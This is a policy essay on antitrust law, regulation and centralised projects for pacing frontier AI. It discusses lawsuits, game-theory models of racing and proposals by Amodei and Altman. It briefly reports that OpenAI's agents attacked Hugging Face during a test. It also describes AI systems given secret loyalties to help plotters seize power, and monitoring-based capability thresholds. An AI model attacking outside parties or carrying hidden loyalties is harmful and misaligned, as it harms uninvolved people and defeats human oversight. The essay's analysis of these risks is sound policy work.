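On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying users across the country, claim the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable. They rely heavily on the chief executives' public support for Amodei's essay, and argue that the coordination began with the employees' letter in July. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

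Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to carry it out. The employees asked for government help in their letter, and Amodei asked in his essay for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought the most useful conversations had not yet taken place. Anthropic also released a new model four days after the plaintiffs sued. Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin may help the plaintiffs more, but he could have been referring to steps OpenAI can take alone, such as admitting evaluators.

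The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. In a separate case that Legal 500 describes, consumers argued that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may have a similar problem, since they would need to show which better model they would have had, and when.

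SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let the company separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the companies made an agreement, and the case was still at an early stage at the start of December.

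The companies also face the opposite demand. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits sued the same four developers and Meta to freeze the development of advanced AI, which the nonprofits called "insane". Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the four groups, including Public Citizen, are relying on California's unfair competition law. If the nonprofits won, the developers could stop together under a court order without conspiring, but a state judge would then be setting the pace of a national industry under a general consumer law.

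### The request for an exemption

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The defence bill is attractive for this because Congress passes one every year. Lawmakers were still negotiating this year's version on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so no exemption had become law through it.

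An antitrust exemption has powerful opponents in Congress and at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are consistent for a company that would slow down only if its rivals did.

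In October, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to protect their business from competitors. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, though Amodei did not describe his proposal that way. Some smaller technology companies share the administration's concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

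An exemption could protect the leading developers from competition, depending on what it allowed. If they limited only themselves, smaller rivals would have a chance to catch up. The leaders would gain if they could share valuable research among themselves, or write expensive standards that everyone else had to meet. Companies have misused safety standards before. The Supreme Court considered one example in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to attend a standards meeting, where their side won by four votes and kept plastic pipes out of a fire safety code.

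Many antitrust specialists think the existing law is flexible enough. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed experts whether agreements to slow development needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that antitrust agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers don't establish what the profession as a whole believes.

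Amodei's side has a stronger case on pacing than on safety cooperation in general. Existing law probably allows developers to share accident reports and test one another's models, and clearer guidance could reassure nervous lawyers. Existing law is much less likely to allow a binding pause, and some proposed exemptions would not allow one either. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft bill, which Felstead supports, would protect the exchange of information and assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It is based on a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks. Neither the bill nor the 2015 law mentions an agreement to stop development.

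### Who would answer for the limit

The possible remedies differ in who would choose the limit on AI development and who could undo it:

| Remedy | Who chooses the limit | Who can withdraw permission | Can customers still bring an antitrust suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Developers | The antitrust agencies | Yes |
| Business review letter | Developers, in a plan they submit | The Justice Department | Yes |
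| Statutory exemption | Developers, within the law's terms | Congress | Not if developers keep to the terms |
| Public limit | A legislature or agency | The legislature, or a court if the limit is unlawful | Not successfully, if developers only obeyed it |

Agencies can issue guidance quickly and correct it easily, but they can also easily withdraw it. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024, and have since asked for public comment on replacing them. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, and for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. These zones would be of little use for pacing because they covered agreements too small to affect competition, and a pacing agreement has to include nearly all the leading developers to work.

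A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. Requesting a letter would force developers to put their plan in writing before acting on it. But the officials would judge the plan's effect on competition, and nobody would have to decide whether the agreed limit was strict enough to protect the public.

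A congressional exemption would give developers the most freedom to cooperate, but it would also remove their customers' main legal defence against a bad agreement. Public supervision could replace some of that protection. US courts already require it when a state allows private businesses to restrict competition. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board controlled by practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because the state did not actively supervise it. Under the same standard, developers could propose a pause, but an official with no stake in the industry would need the power to reject or change it.

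If a public body set the limit, developers would not need to agree on one, and voters would know whom to blame if it was too strict or too weak. Such a body could still suffer regulatory capture, but its decisions would be easier to challenge than a private contract. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that they will lack the votes to override a presidential veto. The Justice Department, which would write the review letters and help prepare the guidance, is also part of the administration that dismissed the companies' request.

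## The case that democratic law should set the pace

A law that set a common limit would let developers slow down together without colluding. The argument for setting that limit through democratic law has four premises: racing harms people who have no part in it, no developer can bind its rivals, a law can bind every developer at once, and only an authority that answers to the people exposed to a risk has the right to decide how much of it they should bear.

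The attack on Hugging Face supports the first premise, since OpenAI's agents targeted a company that had nothing to do with the test. Testimony from OpenAI's leaders supports the second. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Amodei relies on the third premise when he asks for compulsory rules. He warns that one company's defection would endanger the public even if every other company operated safely (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

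These three premises would justify any authority strong enough to command every developer, including an unelected one. Only the fourth premise supports democratic authority in particular, and it concerns people's rights more than developers' incentives.

### The fine and the inspector

In the two-firm example, each firm gets 6 if both are careful and 3 if both race, while a lone racer gets 8 and leaves its careful rival with 1. Each firm therefore gains 2 by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose a law fines any firm that races, and an inspector has some chance of catching it. The law deters racing only if the expected fine, which is the chance of detection times the size of the fine, exceeds 2. A fine of 3 is therefore enough only if the inspector catches more than two in three racers, and a fine of 2 is too small even if the inspector catches them all.

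A higher fine lets a legislature spend less on inspectors only if firms can pay it and believe the government will collect it. A fine of 20 would need a detection rate of only 10% to deter racing, but a firm that can pay no more than 4 will treat it as a fine of 4, and the inspector must then catch more than half of all racers. The firm may also doubt that a government would bankrupt a company whose models run the country's hospitals. Nobody can collect a fine after a sufficiently bad catastrophe, so the inspector has to find the racing before it causes harm.

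Fines also deter less when the inspector makes mistakes. If the inspector catches 80% of racing firms but wrongly accuses 20% of careful ones, racing raises a firm's chance of being fined by only 60 percentage points. With a fine of 3, racing adds 1.8 to the firm's expected fines, which is too little to deter it. Vague rules weaken deterrence further, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less reason to be careful.

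Weaker enforcement can still be useful in the assurance game, where the lone racer gets 5 instead of 8. Without a fine, a firm will take care only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. A fine of 3 with a one-in-three chance of detection lowers that threshold to one-third. An inspector who reports that a firm is being careful also raises its rival's confidence, which a larger fine can't do.

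A law can help even when developers don't regret racing. If mutual racing gave each firm a payoff of 7, a firm whose rival raced would gain 6 by racing too, so the expected fine would have to exceed 6 to deter it. The firms would also have strong reason to oppose the law.

### What each rule would change

Amodei did not always want binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead, hoping to learn enough for better laws later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies.

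The first is risk assessment. Developers would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. This would not change the payoffs in the two-firm example, but it would give inspectors a starting point. thezvi supports the idea and wants independent auditors to check the reports, because he doubts that any law could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but follows a separate policy in practice.

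Amodei's second principle is compulsory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, training or internal use. Controls on internal use matter because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Each model would in effect need permission, although its developer would not need a general licence.

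Blocking a model can deter racing better than a fine. Suppose the inspector blocks the model of any firm it catches racing, so that the firm earns nothing and its rival does as well as if the blocked firm had been careful. Against a careful rival, racing earns 8 only if the firm escapes detection, so being careful is better once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. Against a racing rival, the threshold is 40%, partly because the careful firm gets 6 instead of 1 whenever the inspector catches the other. A detection rate above 40% is therefore enough whatever the rival does, compared with 67% for a fine of 3. Blocking also doesn't depend on the firm's ability to pay.

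The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, who would mainly raise the chance of detecting violations. Amodei's first essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, describes them checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. A voluntary scheme may attract the most careful developers and miss the ones most likely to race. A law would cover both, and could stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator or dismissing a strict one.

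### A speed limit on self-improvement

The fourth principle is a waiting period. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the wait would apply to much more capable models, that a qualified agency could extend it, and that developers could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

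This rule acts on the speed of the race more than on its payoffs. If AI systems became so good at research that building a successor took almost no time, the wait alone would limit how many generations could follow one another in a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improvement would need six generations of models to run its course. The following figures assume that each generation needs the full help of the one before:

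| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what one would expect from a firm that would accept a stricter limit if its rivals had to, but also from one that wants credit for a small sacrifice.

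A developer could keep using its previous model during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than these figures. It could also make many small improvements, each too small to trigger the rule. The forbidden use would take place inside the company, so the rule would depend on evaluators who could see what the company's models were doing. Still, it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a developer waited 60 days than whether it was careful enough.

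The fifth principle is to moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose figures for the thresholds.

Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But they would also restrict computing for safety research, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that such limits can raise the risk when there are few firms. Limits on capability would more directly target what people fear, but a developer may not know what a model can do until it has finished training it. By then, the money has been spent and any dangerous model already exists.

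A public threshold would also give developers a shared estimate of the limit of safe capability, which Fudenberg and Koh's model treats as settled. But if the agency set the threshold too high, every developer could race up to it with official approval.

### Thresholds without an enforcer

Altman and Brockman published their essay hours after Amodei's and also propose thresholds. They want limits on how far superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

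To measure capability, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

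Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind, and a law would serve the same purpose. Yet they give governments no particular role, and they don't say who would check that developers meet the standards or what would happen to one that didn't. In the two-firm example, publishing perplexity figures can raise each firm's confidence in the other, but it leaves the reward for racing unchanged. The added confidence might be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma would call for a penalty, and a private penalty brings antitrust risk.

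The two proposals could work together. Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and a law could require a public agency to calculate it for every developer on the same text.

### When regulation helps and when it wastes benefits

Whether any of these rules helps depends on the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which firms either follow safety precautions or ignore them, and tend to copy whichever approach earns more. Firms that ignore them are faster by a factor *s*, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys all its gains.

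When the prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, the model becomes simple. Payoffs are averages per round, so a firm that finishes 1.5 times as fast effectively wins 1.5 times as much. If the prize is worth 1 and *s* is 1.5, each firm can expect:

| Chance of a setback | If both are careful | If both are careless | If it alone is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
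| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At a 60% risk, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both were careful, but each does better by being careless, so a rule that enforced care would help them. At 20%, the same rule would lower each firm's payoff by 0.10, because the benefit of speed outweighs the danger. At 90%, carelessness destroys so many firms that care spreads without a rule.

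The lower boundary comes from comparing two careful firms with two careless ones. The careful firms do better if 1 exceeds *s*(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. The upper boundary comes from comparing how a careful firm and a careless firm each do against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless. The careful firm averages a quarter of the prize and the careless one three-quarters of *s*(1 − *p*), so care tends to spread if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, regulation helps when *p* is between 33% and 78%. As the number of firms grows, the upper boundary rises until firms can no longer be relied on to become careful on their own.

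If the prize is distant, everyday income matters more and careful firms tend to prevail. Han and colleagues find that firms can then be too cautious for their own good, and that less monitoring would sometimes benefit them.

This is a useful warning against assuming that restricting a race always helps. But the model includes only the racers' payoffs. At a 20% risk, a law would still be worthwhile if the setbacks harmed outsiders by more than the 0.10 that each firm gains from haste. Outsiders would bear most of the harm from the dangers that worry Amodei, so regulation would be justified at risks well below 33%.

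The model also includes a simple penalty, in which a careless firm loses its income for any round in which it is caught. When the prize is close, this hardly affects behaviour, even if the firm also loses its income in every later round, because it can still win the prize. A law that only kept a dangerous model off the market might therefore fail to stop a developer that expected to win everything with the next one. This is a strong argument for extending the power to block models so that it also covers training and internal use.

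### Who may decide how much risk people bear

Han and colleagues' boundaries require experts to estimate the risk, but their estimate doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people who agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may disagree about whether to build it because only one of them is hoping for a cure for a disease. Airline passengers choose to accept the dangers of flying in return for the journey, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe.

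Altman accepts part of this argument. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Answers differ widely. Amodei thinks that stopping development would be undesirable, while the congressman Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. No safety test can settle this dispute. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but they can't remove the managers of a company that privately makes the choice for them.

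Elected representatives can decide what level of risk to allow and leave experts to judge whether a particular AI model exceeds it. They already divide the work this way for medicines and aircraft. Doing the same for AI would weaken the objection that most voters know very little about it.

A more serious problem is that American voters make up only about 3% of the world's population. Congress would answer to a small minority of the people exposed to American AI, and to nobody not yet born. Taken strictly, the fourth premise requires an authority that represents everyone, and no such authority exists. The premise still favours Congress over a board of directors, because far more people can vote out members of Congress than can vote out a company's management, and those voters face the same danger as everyone else.

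### Why several authorities might be better than one

Officials could also abuse the power to block a model by using it against a company that had criticised the government, or by letting a favoured company race. Amodei wants the power to cover only specific risks, with protection against political favouritism and a "well-defined administrative process". These limits would do little to constrain officials who could change them at will. Supporters of pluralist governance, in which many independent bodies check one another, therefore want courts, legislatures and agencies to share the power.

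*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is the classic account of how such checks make promises believable. England's Stuart kings often forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges became harder to dismiss. These limits gave lenders more reason to expect repayment, so the government could borrow far more. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

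The timing is open to dispute. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and moved largely with wars. New institutions may need more time to earn trust than AI developers have.

Even so, the argument fits AI regulation well. A developer that reveals a dangerous flaw to a regulator needs to believe officials won't leak its secrets or punish it for political reasons. If it slows down to comply with a rule, it needs to believe the government will also enforce that rule against its rivals next year. A president who can grant exemptions unilaterally can't credibly promise this. A promise is more credible if several independent bodies would have to act together to break it, although this arrangement also makes urgent changes harder.

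Independent bodies can also correct one another's mistakes. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and thezvi agrees for frontier AI, though he would accept a single national rule on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. If the federal minimum were too lax, one large state could protect its residents without waiting for Congress, and other states could learn from the result. But states could not loosen a federal minimum that was too strict, so developers would have to persuade Congress, the agency or a court to change it.

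### Ostrom's conditions

Many economists expected shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems to be ruined unless the state or a private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had looked after such resources for generations under their own rules. In Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Enforcement took little effort, because anyone who took another boat's spot would meet that boat there the same morning.

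Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others:

| Ostrom's condition | How far frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: there are few developers, but open-weight models help newcomers |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Poorly: the technology changes faster than most rules |
| A say in the rules for those they affect | Partly: developers have one, most of the people at risk do not |
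| Monitors who answer to the users | Barely: in November 2026, one developer had one team with employee-like access |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Not yet, though a law could create them |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Poorly: lawsuits can take longer than a generation of models |
| Freedom to organise | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
| Layers of organisation from local to large | Partly: states and nations have institutions, but the global layer is thin |

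A law could support self-government by supplying several of the missing conditions, including monitors, graduated penalties and permission to cooperate. Congress could set the limit and the penalties and leave developers and evaluators to work out the detailed tests, as in Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets.

Ostrom later used the term polycentric for systems with many partly independent centres of decision. Her studies of American police showed that the best size for an authority depends on the task. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls, while specialised services such as crime laboratories benefited from larger scale. In AI, many bodies could audit companies and investigate incidents, but few could afford the experts and secure facilities needed to test whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

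Ostrom's evidence is weakest for the most important risk, that a model's first serious failure might be a catastrophe. The fishers of Alanya spent about a decade adjusting their system by trial and error, and they bore the consequences of their own mistakes. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues warned that global problems are harder because they involve more people, change faster and leave "only one globe" on which to experiment. Graduated penalties and gradual learning suit late reports, poor security and small accidents, but they are much less suitable for preventing a catastrophe. To do that, a law would have to rely on the power to block a model before anyone knew for certain that it was unsafe.

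## The case for centralised state coordination, and the case against it

Even if a government can block any model, it still has to find the developers that break its rules, and the others can keep racing up to the limit. Supporters of centralised state coordination want to end the race by putting the main projects under one public authority. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a well-known case for this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but not during the rapid self-improvement he expects. During that period, somebody would have to decide very quickly whether an ambiguous safety test justified delaying a training run by three months, perhaps just as spies reported that China was racing ahead. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusts it more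 than he trusts startups.

### Four kinds of centralisation

The most familiar proposal is a national project that absorbs the private developers. Aschenbrenner expects the leading American companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He also expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might have a relationship with the military like Boeing's, and sell civilian products once the most dangerous period has passed.

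His main argument is about who should command superintelligent AI, which he expects to be a decisive weapon. He argues that a chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the government, and that few people would want Elon Musk to have the final say over nuclear weapons. The laws, courts and customs that restrain the US military have lasted for centuries, he writes, while AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is probably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

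Some on the left reach a similar conclusion because they distrust the wealthy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, and that the argument is always the same.

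A state can also direct private firms without absorbing them. The *2024 Executive Summary* of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the program it describes is closer to ordinary defence contracting. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would assign a "DX" rating to the equipment they need, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

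This arrangement would keep the companies' skills and give them public money, but its stated purpose is "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the contracts to speed the companies up, although a government could also use such contracts to make every company slow down.

Other proposals would have several countries build AI together, often on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory that 12 European states founded in 1954. These proposals differ in whether they would stop other developers. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed that European states and their partners spend €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy AI. The laboratory would give public researchers computing power they can't afford now, but it would also add another competitor. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti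 and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one shared institution be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and that its member countries ban all other attempts.

Aschenbrenner favours a coalition of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries that gave up their own projects. Its members could also check one another. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, includes a draft treaty and tentatively concludes that a project run by several governments is feasible and desirable.

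The most ambitious form of centralised coordination is a single world authority. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making body at the top a "singleton". It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a machine. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no independent rivals, but if it were bad, there would be nobody outside it to resist.

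Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why a central authority might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless the world is much better governed than it is now. If each major invention had a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, 1,000 inventions would carry a 63% chance of producing at least one. Bostrom argues that surviving a black ball could require intensive surveillance to stop individuals, or global governance to stop states whose incentives push them towards disaster. He doesn't conclude that the world should create these powers, because they could also sustain a tyranny.

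The four arrangements leave different races in place:

| Arrangement | Who sets the pace | Which races remain |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | With other countries |
| State direction of private firms | The firms, unless the state sets a limit | Among the firms, and with other countries |
| Joint project that replaces its members' own | The member states | With countries outside it |
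| World authority | One global body | Only between groups inside it |

### Spending a lead on safety

In the two-firm example, a single owner of both firms would add their payoffs together. The total is 12 if both are careful, 9 if one races and 6 if both race, so the owner would have both firms be careful without needing trust, inspectors or fines.

Armstrong and colleagues' model, with all capabilities public and enmity at 1, shows what the owner might do when a foreign rival remains. The leader's safety level then equals its lead. Suppose the two best American companies have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, and the best Chinese developer has 1.0. The results of a merger depend on what else changes:

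| Situation | American leader | Closest rival | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American companies stay separate | 1.5 | 1.4 | 90% |
| They merge and nothing else changes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| They merge, and pooled chips add 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 30% |
| They merge, and bureaucracy costs 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Pooled chips add 0.2, but China responds by adding 0.65 | 1.7 | 1.65 | 95% |

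The merger reduces the risk as long as the merged project's lead over China is larger than the lead one American company had over the other. OpenAI and Anthropic are less than two months apart and Chinese models are an average of seven months behind, so the merger would do harm only if it shortened the American lead by more than about five months. This is a strong argument for centralisation if the danger comes mainly from rivalry between American companies.

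Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to expect part of the lead to disappear. China might pool its own developers, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A larger organisation might also be slower and less inventive. Even if the lead grew, a government that had merged the companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause near the finish. The model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that teams always use their lead in the way that suits them best.

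A law could provide some of the same benefit. If it held both American companies to a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 50%, as in the simple merger, and neither company would disappear. Forethought thinks that regulating the worst effects of racing between Western projects is fairly feasible, and that competition to look responsible would help. Aschenbrenner thinks events would move too fast for regulators. Much of the case for a national project depends on which of them is right.

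### Security, secrecy and second opinions

A lead in AI is worth little if somebody steals the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company could not resist a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and that only the government could provide strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centres. He thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a government-run project.

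If five companies have equally good models and each has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer. But Forethought points out that a single project would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The advantage would disappear if extra effort by foreign spies raised the single project's risk to 41%. The government could also provide or require strong security for several companies, although this would probably cost more than protecting one project.

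Combining the projects could reduce the number of safety methods tried. If five developers test unrelated methods and each method has a 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one works. A project that backs only one method has a 30% chance. A sensible director would back several, as the Manhattan Project did when it enriched uranium in more than one way and also made plutonium. A single project could then share a successful method immediately, whereas a company might keep it from the others. But all the teams would answer to the same director, who could overrule them all to meet a deadline.

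Rival companies also examine one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and they have the expertise and a commercial reason to notice each other's failures. A classified project would have no domestic rival, and might have no customers or independent evaluators who could warn the public. Secrecy can keep warnings even from insiders, as when Soviet officials didn't tell Chernobyl's operators about known flaws in their reactor. A single project would also make the whole country depend on the same systems, though it would reduce the number of organisations that could lose control of an AI system.

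Public ownership can also weaken the courts' power to hold AI developers liable. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claimed that AI companies had begun to welcome government involvement partly to shift their legal liabilities. Karp was guessing at his competitors' motives, and the article notes that neither Altman nor Amodei has used the word "nationalisation". But he is right that ownership affects liability. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned awards to people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada, because the government is immune from lawsuits over many policy decisions. The government could pay for a much larger disaster than any company could, but the victims might have to persuade Congress to pay them.

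### Who would control the authority

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of people such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders who replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to themselves would no longer need that cooperation. The leaders of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others believed to be neutral, such as military robots that had passed security tests. A few officials could also reserve for themselves the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power gradually.

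A company could try all this too, which is why Aschenbrenner doesn't trust one. But other companies would have comparable systems and experts who might expose the plot, and the government would have power independent of the company. A national project would remove the domestic competitors and tie the remaining developer closely to the government. Heads of state, military officers and project leaders, whom Davidson and colleagues consider the most likely plotters, would then be working together.

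Their proposed remedies include rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to frontier systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be difficult if one project had absorbed them all. Aschenbrenner recognises some of the danger. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

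Forethought considers other safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbidding the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. A company with competitors has to sell its best products or lose customers, but a state monopoly would share its models only as long as its policy required it, and a later leader could change the policy.

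*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower loss of democratic control. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with other countries and increase growth. The companies take over much of the economy, and security concerns then lead them to form partnerships with the state. As AI replaces workers and soldiers, governments depend less on citizens for income and armies, so those in power have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. England's kings, by contrast, had to accept Parliament partly because they needed taxes.

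Carvalho presents this scenario as an unlikely catastrophe. The scenario is also a reason not to leave AI to the market, since the concentration begins with private companies. He regards competition policy as a critical tool for preventing it, and a national project would give up that tool.

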